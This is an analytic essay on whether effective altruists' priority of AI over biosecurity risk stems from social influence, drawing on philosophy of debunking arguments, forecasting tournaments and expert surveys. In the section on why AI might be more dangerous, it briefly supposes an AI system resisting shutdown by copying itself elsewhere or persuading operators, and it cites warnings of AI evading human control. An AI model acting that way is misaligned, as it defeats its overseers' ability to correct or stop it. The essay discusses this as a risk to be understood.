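Warnings could also help established companies by leading to rules that keep out competitors. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to shut out the competition. A slowdown's effect on competition would depend on how governments design it. If three companies are six months ahead and only they have to slow down, their rivals can catch up. But if every developer needs an expensive licence, the leaders can still operate, while a new company may not be able to afford one.

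Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the theory that its warnings of extinction are advertising. If fear of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic should have emphasised it to investors, but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. The warning is also poor evidence of sincerity, because companies routinely list everything that could go wrong so that shareholders can't complain later. Anthropic seems to describe the danger more forcefully to governments and the public than to investors, as we would expect if it thought the warnings were bad for its share price.

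The letter is decent evidence that concern about AI isn't just marketing, but employees can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer solutions that suit their company. The letter doesn't discuss biosecurity, so it is no evidence that AI deserves more resources than biosecurity does.

### What biosecurity offered instead

Biosecurity has powerful institutions of its own. A specialist can work for a health ministry, a defence agency or a university, with much better access to officials than an AI researcher had in 2015. Some effective altruists have taken this route into policy. *Doing EA Better* mentions Jason Matheny, who went from the Future of Humanity Institute to founding a security research centre and then to running RAND, a large American policy institute. But public-sector jobs rarely make anyone rich, and they don't come with shares.

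Biotechnology companies can offer high pay and shares, and the COVID-19 vaccines made some people very wealthy. But most of these companies work on ordinary diseases or sell tools to researchers. Few of their jobs involve preventing the worst engineered pandemics, and their founders did not come from the same forums and shared houses as effective altruists. No company with effective altruist founders has played the role in biosecurity that Anthropic has played in AI safety.

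Someone worried about AI can join a company that builds it and hope to make it safer, as Karnofsky did, but someone worried about engineered pathogens would find it much harder to justify joining a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous. Biosecurity specialists more often try to regulate such work from outside, so they have fewer chances to acquire shares in a fast-growing company through their work.

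Early knowledge of new developments probably also spreads less easily in biosecurity than in AI, because of biosecurity's norms of secrecy. An effective altruist at a party in San Francisco could learn a lot about where AI was heading, but much less about pathogens.

This contrast helps explain why AI safety gained so many more staff, especially after the laboratories became rich. It explains the ratings less well, since most effective altruists work at neither kind of institution.

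Closeness to the laboratories may eventually help biosecurity as well. Jeff Kaufman, who directs work on detecting pathogens at SecureBio, was one of the first people to publicly discuss what Anthropic's wealth would mean for charities. If TechCrunch's estimates are right, employees' gifts and the company's matching shares could be worth about $76 billion. One percent of that would be $760 million, about five times the 2026 biosecurity funding that Coefficient Giving had announced when it published its figures.

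## Does a social cause discredit a belief?

Suppose a critic could prove that an effective altruist puts AI ahead of biosecurity because she found LessWrong as a teenager and now lives with people who work at Anthropic. That would explain her belief, but she could still be right about AI. Philosophers disagree about how much learning this should lower her confidence.

### When origins matter

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim solely by where it came from. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, calls it a fallacy of relevance, because a claim's history may be informative without settling whether the claim is true. For example, it would be fallacious to conclude that AI isn't dangerous because effective altruists learned to fear it from a man who writes Harry Potter fan fiction.

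*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry on the Blog of the APA, gives a real example of a bad argument from a belief's origins. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used that history to argue against bans elsewhere. The argument was bad because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

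Boudry thinks people use the label too freely, however. He thinks a belief's origins become irrelevant only when the belief has very strong independent support. If you can prove that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter that you were drunk when you learned it. But if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then find out that he has persecutory delusions, you will stop taking his suspicion seriously, because he would probably say the same thing whether or not anyone was listening.

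This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses support because its cause had nothing to do with whether it is true. If people would have held a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is poor evidence for it.

A belief with a social cause can still depend on the facts. A student might start worrying about AI because a friend at a laboratory shows her what an unreleased model can do. The cause is social, but an unimpressive model wouldn't have worried her. If she worries instead because everyone at dinner does and she wants to be invited back, she would worry regardless of what the model could do. A critic who wants to debunk the priority given to AI has to show that it spread mainly in the second way.

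The case for prioritizing AI is much weaker than the case against smoking but much stronger than the friend's case against the CIA. People can examine its arguments, but nobody has anything close to a proof, so its origins matter to some extent.

### Where White and Vavova disagree

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it was sound.

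Many effective altruists could tell a similar story, with LessWrong in place of Oxford and a school of public health in place of Harvard.

A cause does not always discredit a belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Cohen's choice of university, by contrast, is what Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an irrelevant influence, something that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

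White and Vavova disagree about why such influences should worry anyone. White thinks they matter because of other things, such as disagreement. He thinks Cohen should worry because equally able people with the same arguments reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova replies that people can have reason to worry even when nobody disagrees with them. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into sharing a belief, anyone who found out should doubt the belief. She considers disagreement and irrelevant influence two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake.

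White and Vavova also disagree about how much reassurance people need to keep a belief. A strict rule would require people to lose confidence in a belief unless they had independent reason to think they were reliable about it. White distrusts this rule because it leads to doubt about almost everything, since nobody can check all their faculties without using some of them. He concludes that people may sometimes trust their own reasoning without an independent check. Vavova also rejects the strict rule, but thinks White gives up too much. She proposes that people revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To judge this, they have to set aside the belief and the arguments that led them to it.

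She illustrates her rule with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They won't say which half you were in. You can't use your belief that pet therapy works as evidence that you were shown no cues, because the experiment has put that belief in doubt.

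An effective altruist would make the same mistake if she reasoned that she was lucky to find LessWrong because AI is clearly the greatest danger. Karnofsky's growing trust in effective altruists came close to this mistake, because it rested partly on their early attention to AI. A good record of forecasting unrelated events would be a better reason to trust them. Vavova would allow such a reason even if someone learned of it on LessWrong, as long as it didn't assume that the community was right about AI.

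The experimenter might have been influenced by someone else's subliminal cues too, but she has no evidence that she was, so she needn't worry. By the same standard, a critic who says only that effective altruists might be copying their friends has given them no reason to change their minds. The forum writer who admitted to being swayed by social effects gave some evidence, though only about one person.

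The finding that LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of putting AI first is harder to use. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to study philosophy, so their graduates' disagreement suggested that something had gone wrong at one of them, and it could have been his. LessWrong and a school of public health are not equally good places to learn about either danger, since a LessWrong member probably knows more about AI and an epidemiologist more about pathogens. Neither is especially well placed to compare the two, which is a reason for both to be less confident in their ranking.

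On White's view, if effective altruists persuaded everyone else, most of the worry about the social causes of their belief would go away, because the disagreement would be gone. Vavova would still want to know how everyone had come to agree.

### The same questions for biosecurity and for the critics

The sociologist David Bloor, who helped found an influential school of science studies at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1976 that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs", as quoted in *SOCI 325*, a university course on the sociology of science. This symmetry principle rules out explaining true beliefs by evidence and false ones by social pressure.

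Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that the principle calls for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and that critics had misread it as saying they are equally valid. He also rejected the idea that evidence has no influence on scientists. In his original statement, social causes work alongside other kinds of causes.

The belief that biosecurity should be a priority needs a social explanation as much as the belief that AI should be. The pandemic probably raised biosecurity's ratings. It was good evidence that governments handle outbreaks badly, but much weaker evidence about how likely someone is to engineer a pathogen that could end humanity, which is what most concerns longtermists. Some of the rise may have come from fear, constant news coverage and the respectability of worrying about a danger everyone could see. If so, biosecurity's later fall was partly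 a correction, and it is a mistake to treat the 2022 ratings as the community's unbiased opinion.

Biosecurity specialists also have careers, budgets and friendships that depend on people taking pathogens seriously. Their norms of secrecy discourage them from describing threats in detail, which makes those threats hard for outsiders to check.

Bloor wanted sociologists to apply their explanations to sociology as well. Critics of effective altruism work in fields that compete with AI safety for money and public attention. An academic may gain standing among colleagues by dismissing a movement they already find strange, and a journalist can get more readers for a story about a powerful clique than for one about sensible, well-read people. When most computer scientists considered alignment a fringe concern, their opinion had social causes too. If having a social cause were enough to discredit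 a belief, the critics' beliefs would be discredited as much as the ones they criticise.

Some social causes distort judgement more than others, so anyone making a debunking argument has to compare how the two sides came to their views. Someone who shows that friendship affected effective altruists' opinions about AI must also show that it misled them more than professional loyalty misled people who favour biosecurity.

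### Who looked for the counterarguments?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a different kind of debunking argument in 2023. He argued that people had put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for AI risk than arguments against it. A reader who weighs the available arguments fairly may then end up too worried, because she has seen a skewed sample. Sempere still thought AI risk was important, but he disagreed with people who considered catastrophe almost certain.

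Suppose there are ten equally good arguments on each side of the question of whether AI is dangerous. Many clever people look for arguments that it is and find eight, while only a few look for arguments that it isn't and find two. A fair-minded reader then sees eight arguments for danger and two against, although the true balance is even. Nothing is wrong with the eight, and she hasn't reasoned badly about them. A commenter on the Blog of the APA essay described the general problem. If clever people could build equally strong arguments for either side but all favour one, their arguments may be sound and still be little evidence of which side is right.

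Defenders could reply that a long search doesn't turn a bad argument into a good one, so readers should examine the arguments and stop worrying about who paid for them. This is partly right, but readers can't examine a counterargument that nobody has found, and a single good one might outweigh all eight arguments.

Defenders can also say that plenty of outsiders had a motive to look for counterarguments. AI companies would have benefited from showing that their products were safe, and an academic could have made a name by refuting Bostrom. But it is doubtful that they tried hard, at least in the early years. If most experts were as uninterested as Karnofsky concluded, they probably weren't looking, so their failure to produce a good counterargument was less reassuring than it seemed. The defense is more convincing today because far more people study AI risk, and many of them are hostile to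 effective altruism.

A third reply is that effort partly follows evidence. Researchers spend more time on an idea that survives its first few critics, so an unequal search could mean that the early arguments were good. It could also mean that funders liked them, and we can't tell which from the amount of effort alone.

Sempere's argument is about the size of the risk from AI, but a version of it also applies to the comparison with biosecurity. People worried about AI have published their most frightening scenarios, while biosecurity's norms of secrecy have kept many of its scenarios private. An effective altruist who compares what she has read about each danger therefore sees the full case for worrying about AI but only part of the case for worrying about pathogens. This would favour AI even if everyone were honest and careful. But secrecy may also protect weak claims about pathogens from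 criticism, so we can't be sure that the full case would be stronger.

### How much support does a social cause remove?

An invented example can show how much evidence a community's endorsement provides. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI deserves priority over biosecurity. You then learn that effective altruists have looked into the question and endorse AI. Suppose also that they had a 90% chance of endorsing AI if it deserves priority and a 30% chance if it doesn't.

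In 1,000 such cases, AI would deserve priority in 500, and the community would endorse it in 450 of those. The community would also wrongly endorse it in 150 of the other 500. Of the 600 endorsements, 450 would be correct, so an endorsement should raise your estimate of the probability that AI deserves priority from 50% to 75%.

If a strong social pull leads the community to endorse AI 95% of the time when it deserves priority and 80% of the time when it doesn't, there will be 475 correct endorsements and 400 mistaken ones. An endorsement should then raise your estimate that AI deserves priority only to about 54%.

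| How the community reaches its view | Endorses AI when it deserves priority | Endorses AI when it doesn't | Your estimate after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by following the evidence | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| With a strong social pull towards AI | 95% | 80% | About 54% |
| Equal chance of either of the above | 92.5% | 55% | About 63% |
| Would endorse AI regardless | 95% | 95% | 50% |

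The social pull makes the community's endorsement weaker evidence for the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Even in the last row, your estimate only returns to its starting point of 50%. It could fall below that only if the community were more likely to endorse AI when AI didn't deserve priority than when it did, and critics rarely claim that.

The third row is closest to Vavova's experiment, because you don't know whether the pull was strong. You should lose some confidence but not all of it, and more if you think a strong pull was likely.

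A debunking argument should most affect people who defer to the community. In the example, someone who believes in AI priority only because effective altruists do should lower her confidence from 75% to 54% if she discovers a strong social pull toward that view. Someone who has studied the arguments carefully may have reasons that don't depend on the community's opinion, and she should keep the confidence they justify. But if she found all her arguments on the community's forums, the problem Sempere describes applies to her too.

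Nobody has measured these percentages for effective altruism, and the evidence from its history is mixed. Biosecurity's ratings rose and fell around the pandemic, which suggests that members respond to events. AI's ratings rose early, which could mean either that members would have come to favour AI whatever happened or that they had good arguments early.

### What would restore the support

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which an irrelevant influence doesn't oblige people to give up a belief but does give them a reason to address the worry it raises. Effective altruists' belief that AI should take priority looks like such a case. They don't have to abandon it because of their history, but they have a reason to find out whether that history misled them.

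People who suspect that a social influence shaped their belief could ask others who were never exposed to it. Suppose that, after allowing for the social pull, you think there is a 54% chance that AI deserves priority, and you then consult a group with no ties to effective altruism. Its members would endorse AI 70% of the time when it deserves priority, which is less often than the community would, and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If they endorse AI, your estimate should rise to about 73%, nearly as high as if the community had had no strong pull toward AI.

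This works only if the group's members reached their views independently of each other. Ten professors who all changed their minds after reading *Superintelligence* provide closer to one independent opinion than ten. Outsiders also have their own biases, so the most valuable agreement would come from people with a reason to resist the conclusion. An epidemiologist who has spent her career on pandemics and still ranks AI higher is stronger evidence than a machine-learning researcher who does. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who concluded that biosecurity deserved more resources would be especially good evidence for biosecurity. It would take surveys to find out whether outside experts do rank AI above engineered pandemics.

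The other way to restore support for a belief is to check the arguments directly. A good check would expose a mistake no matter who made it. A mathematical proof is the ideal, since even a biased reader can follow each step and see whether it holds. Rereading the arguments isn't enough, because a participant in Vavova's experiment who went back to the data the same afternoon would probably find it just as convincing.

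Parts of the case for AI priority can be checked in a similar way. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it deceives its users or helps with a dangerous experiment, and a sceptic can repeat the test. Other parts, such as how likely a superhuman system is to turn against people, depend entirely on judgement. To check those, effective altruists could pay capable sceptics to look for the best counterarguments and publish whatever they found. This would also begin to correct the imbalance that Sempere described.

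## Do people outside the community also rank AI above engineered pandemics?

People with no ties to effective altruism can help show whether its social history has misled it, because they reached their views by other routes. They could agree with effective altruists that AI is dangerous, that it is more dangerous than engineered pathogens, or that it should get more resources. A virologist might believe that AI could end humanity but think an engineered virus is more likely to. Or she might think AI is the greater danger but that extra money would achieve more against viruses. Most public warnings about AI support only the claim that it is dangerous.

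### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both AI and engineered pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 80 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear war and other threats. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

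Williams reported the median forecasts for 2100 in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and Hadshar did so in a companion post on AI. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
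| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

AI ranks above pathogens in both columns, but the specialists' column compares estimates from different groups. About 30 AI experts judged AI and only seven biorisk experts judged pathogens, and each group may have exaggerated the danger it studies. Williams also reports a fairer comparison, in which all the experts as a single group considered biological risks less likely than AI to cause either outcome. However, the pooled result doesn't show whether the biorisk experts themselves ranked AI higher, which would be the most convincing evidence.

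Superforecasters thought AI was about 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. They gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which brings the total for disease to 1.8%, close to the figure for AI. On these estimates, someone who wants to prevent mass death has only slightly more reason to worry about AI than about disease, while someone who cares mainly about extinction has far more. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than either to cause a catastrophe, at 4%.

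The ratio of 38 is also fragile, because superforecasters cut their estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens about tenfold during the tournament. With their initial pathogen estimate, they would have rated AI only about four times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

Participants also had less chance to test their views on extinction from pathogens than on extinction from AI, which they debated for months. The organisers feared that debating how a pathogen could end humanity would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about that risk only in separate surveys, without written reasons. The AI debate probably made little difference, since Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither superforecasters nor specialists materially changed the other side's views.

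### How independent were the forecasters?

Many of the experts had some connection with effective altruism. The organisers advertised for experts on the EA Forum in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute also approached organisations working on existential risk, academic departments and laboratories. About 500 people applied. Comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the institute's finding that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

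The experts' ranking is poor evidence of independent agreement, because an unusually high share of them, for a group of experts, had been to a meetup. Going to one meetup is a weak tie, though, and some of them may have disliked what they heard. The superforecasters' ranking is much better evidence, because about nine in ten had never been to a meetup and the group still ranked AI above engineered pandemics.

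Nobody knows how well superforecasters can predict events decades away. The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts, but it couldn't usefully promise anyone a bonus in 2100. Ezra Karger, its research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that participants instead gave their own long-run estimates without payment, and could earn money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, but superforecasters are also a small group who often talk to each other, so they can guess one another's answers more easily.

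People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pathogens and nuclear war. A gloomy outlook could therefore explain why some people gave high numbers for everything, but not why both groups put AI above pathogens.

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such numbers.

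### What has changed since 2022?

Participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts predate the recent jump in AI's abilities. The institute later checked 38 short-run forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

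Superforecasters who completed the final survey gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. The median rose to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. If they now expect such AI sooner than they did in 2022, they should probably put the risk from AI further above the risk from pathogens than they did then.

However, AI progress may also make pathogens more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI passed certain tests, such as matching expert teams at solving problems in virology experiments. Over ten years, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from about 3% to about 14%. Such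 an epidemic would be far smaller than the tournament's catastrophes, and the experts weren't comparing it with other dangers from AI.

Newer surveys mostly cover AI alone or AI's effect on biological risks, and none seems to have repeated the tournament's comparison. The best evidence that outsiders rank AI above engineered pandemics is therefore about four years old.

### From science fiction to a 10% risk

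In 2017 Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who now works on detecting pathogens, tried to find out why people disagreed about AI. He knew effective altruists who were very worried. But he recalled in *Trying to Do More Good* (2024) that AI researchers he had met through school, some at Google Brain and DeepMind, thought the concerns were "science fiction speculation". He spent two months interviewing people on both sides, including Dario Amodei, but made little progress on the main disagreements.

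Kaufman's friends were few, but they knew the technology well and many effective altruists would have taken their opinions seriously. In 2017 the opinions of outsiders like these were a reason to doubt that AI should take priority. Kaufman's later move to biosecurity is weak evidence of which danger he considers greater. He had looked into biosecurity in 2017 too and found nothing that suited his skills. By 2022 some projects did, and he wanted technical work he could do in person in Boston.

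AI Impacts, a research group with roots in effective altruism, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its questions have stayed nearly the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%.

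The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%.

Low participation is a bigger problem. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Suppose only 30% of the researchers invited would put the risk at 10% or more. If they were about two and a half times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up just over half of the replies. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), most groups of researchers answered the 2023 survey at similar rates. This suggests that differences in background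 had little effect on who replied, but differences in opinion could still have had one.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. The two questions describe similar achievements, yet the answers are 56 years apart. This sensitivity to wording is a reason not to put much weight on the exact figure for extinction.

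The survey shows that many AI researchers outside effective altruism now take the danger from AI seriously. It can't show whether they rank AI above engineered pandemics, because its figure is only for AI. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction might give engineered pathogens 2% or 15%. AI researchers are also no better qualified than other scientists to judge pathogens. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative that also gives a figure only for AI. Its more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would kill over a million people or cost more than $100 billion within five years, which is a much less severe disaster than extinction.

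### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern deep learning, are probably the best-known outsiders to warn of extinction from AI. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added, "nobody knows how to estimate it". In March of that year, Bengio testified to Canada's House of Commons that AI models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports both statements.

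Hinton made his name decades before effective altruism existed and had good reason to hope that his life's work was safe, so his concern is stronger evidence than that of someone who entered the field because they were worried about AI. Bengio had the same reason to resist the conclusion, but he was less isolated from the community. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research at his institute in Montreal in 2017, years before he began warning the public. The grant may not have changed his mind, but it makes it harder to argue that he reached his view without the movement's help.

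Hinton and Bengio have also known each other for decades, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has long dismissed the danger, so their worry doesn't show that the field's founders agree.

Some people who look like outsiders in news reports have ties to the community. Under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Semafor highlighted Paul Christiano's fear of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano is an accomplished AI researcher, but his opinion isn't independent of the community because he has ties to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky.

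Hinton and Bengio's warnings don't show whether they rank AI above pandemics. Bengio signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign it whichever of the three risks they considered worst. Hinton includes the design of "very nasty" biological viruses among the ways AI could kill people, so his warning is partly about engineered pathogens.

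### What do biosecurity specialists believe?

Effective altruists can't assume that specialists share even their level of concern about pathogens. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, argues that most experts are deeply sceptical of Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad, a philosopher who often criticises the movement's risk estimates, supports this with several kinds of evidence:

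- Catherine Jefferson and colleagues called it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties, and expected any attack to be crude.
- David Sarpong and colleagues criticised alarmist headlines about amateur biology.
- A thousand-page report for the US government on research that can make pathogens more dangerous modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths.
- An expert on the Soviet biological weapons programme concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

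This is weak evidence for a claim about most experts. Thorstad chose the examples and doesn't say how many specialists disagree. The examples also mostly concern past or present dangers, whereas Ord was estimating what might happen over a century of progress in biotechnology. A commenter on Thorstad's post pointed out that a specialist could agree that today's terrorists would fail and still worry about terrorists in 2085. Eighty million deaths would be about 1% of humanity, but a report's writers may leave extinction out of their model without considering it impossible.

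The tournament's biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%. That is less than a third of Ord's figure, but it doesn't suggest deep scepticism, especially since Ord also counts disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery. The experts raised their estimate slightly during the tournament, while the superforecasters cut theirs. But only seven of the original 14 experts answered the final survey. The institute also thought its recruits were probably more worried about catastrophes than, say, people attending the Global Health Security Conference.

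A representative survey might therefore find less concern than the tournament did, which would support Thorstad. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They said that biological weapons were hard to make and nearly impossible to aim, and she concluded that AI might do little to change this in the near term. Her sociological explanation is that the people who understand the danger best seldom write about it publicly, so most public discussion comes from advocacy groups, whose incentives push them to emphasize the worst cases.

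Even specialists who start from similar questions can disagree enormously. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the skills and equipment to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps two or three times as many with the private sector included. The other estimated only 40 to 70 in universities. They disagreed mainly about how hard it is to turn an assembled genome into a working virus and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night.

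If Thorstad is right about pathogens, his argument could strengthen the case for prioritising AI. Reducing the estimated risk from pathogens by a factor of ten while leaving the AI estimate unchanged would make the ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk ten times as large. Thorstad also criticises effective altruists' estimates of AI risk, but if they exaggerated both risks equally, the ratio would stay the same. To reverse the ranking, a critic would have to show that they exaggerated AI risk more.

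### Would outsiders give AI more resources?

The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, assign 100 new researchers who could work in many fields, and spend $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. According to Hadshar, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the final survey superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Both groups therefore always gave AI more than biological risks.

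The superforecasters' answers are the best evidence that people outside the community would also have prioritized AI in 2022. They gave AI more of the extra money than nuclear weapons, even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded.

Disagreement about timing could also affect how people divide resources. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with sharply different views of AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. But when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of disasters, the sceptics estimated 30% and the concerned group 40%. Someone who agrees with these sceptics might reasonably spend more on pandemics now and more on AI later.

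The answers about extra money and researchers may also be out of date, because AI safety has grown a lot since 2022. A forecaster who would have given the next $10,000 to AI in 2022 might give it to biosecurity today, even if she still thinks each danger is as serious as she did then.

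## Do the arguments for putting AI first hold up on their own?

Forecasters and effective altruists could all be wrong, so the reasons for putting AI first matter more than how many people accept them. Defenders of this priority mainly argue that AI could cause a catastrophe in more ways than a pathogen could, that it could work against anyone trying to stop it, and that it could shape the whole future even without a catastrophe.

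### Why AI might be the greater danger

To harm people, a pathogen has to get into their bodies, which have evolved defences over millions of years and which medical researchers keep finding new ways to help. A hostile AI system could also attack computer networks, power grids, financial markets or political institutions, few of which were designed with an intelligent attacker in mind. A good respirator protects its wearer from almost any airborne virus, but fixing a flaw in a bank's software doesn't protect the power grid.

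Having more routes to disaster doesn't automatically make AI more dangerous. Twenty independent routes, each with a 0.1% chance, give a total risk of about 2%, which is less than a single route with a 3% chance. Anyone who uses this argument still has to estimate how likely each route is.

The argument about defences is stronger, but it depends on what kind of AI people build. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it can't anticipate one. An AI system that was trying to gain power could notice that its operators planned to shut it down, then copy itself elsewhere or persuade one of them to leave it running. A terrorist can plan ahead too, but he can do little to redirect a pathogen after releasing it. The argument doesn't apply to an AI system that only answers questions and has no goals of its own.

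Governments also have much more experience with disease than with AI. A treaty bans biological weapons, laboratories follow safety rules, and doctors report outbreaks to national and international bodies. AI has newer and weaker equivalents, so each extra person working on it might have more to fix. But old institutions can fail too. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord writes that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control didn't live up to his high opinion of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that afterwards British and American spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing.

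Some longtermists argue that nobody who cares about the far future can be neutral about AI. They expect that a superintelligent system will either kill everyone, pursue goals that differ from ours without doing great harm, or help people get far more of whatever they value.

To see how much a better future could add to the case for AI, suppose that if humanity survives, the future is equally likely to be worth 100 units or 40, an average of 70. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point then adds 0.7 units. Raising the chance of the better future from 50% to 51% adds up to 0.6. Work on AI that did both would be worth nearly twice as much as work on pandemics that only reduced the chance of extinction by the same amount.

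However, it is much easier to know that extinction would be bad than to know which actions today would improve life centuries from now. People also have to survive long enough to build advanced AI. Even if most people survived, a severe pandemic in the next ten years could change who builds AI and how careful they are.

### Does the case need an intelligence explosion?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic argument for AI risk relies on the singularity hypothesis, which is that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than any human. If one system gained such an advantage within days or months, nobody else would have time to respond. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis requires a rate of growth for which nobody has given good evidence.

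Growth has to be extraordinarily fast to count as an explosion. A quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Rapid growth also often stops. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

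Thorstad thinks that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. A single slow step can also limit a whole process. If an AI system could speed up only nine-tenths of the work, the process could become at most ten times faster. Physical limits can also slow growth, since chips overheat and factories take time to build.

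His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance.

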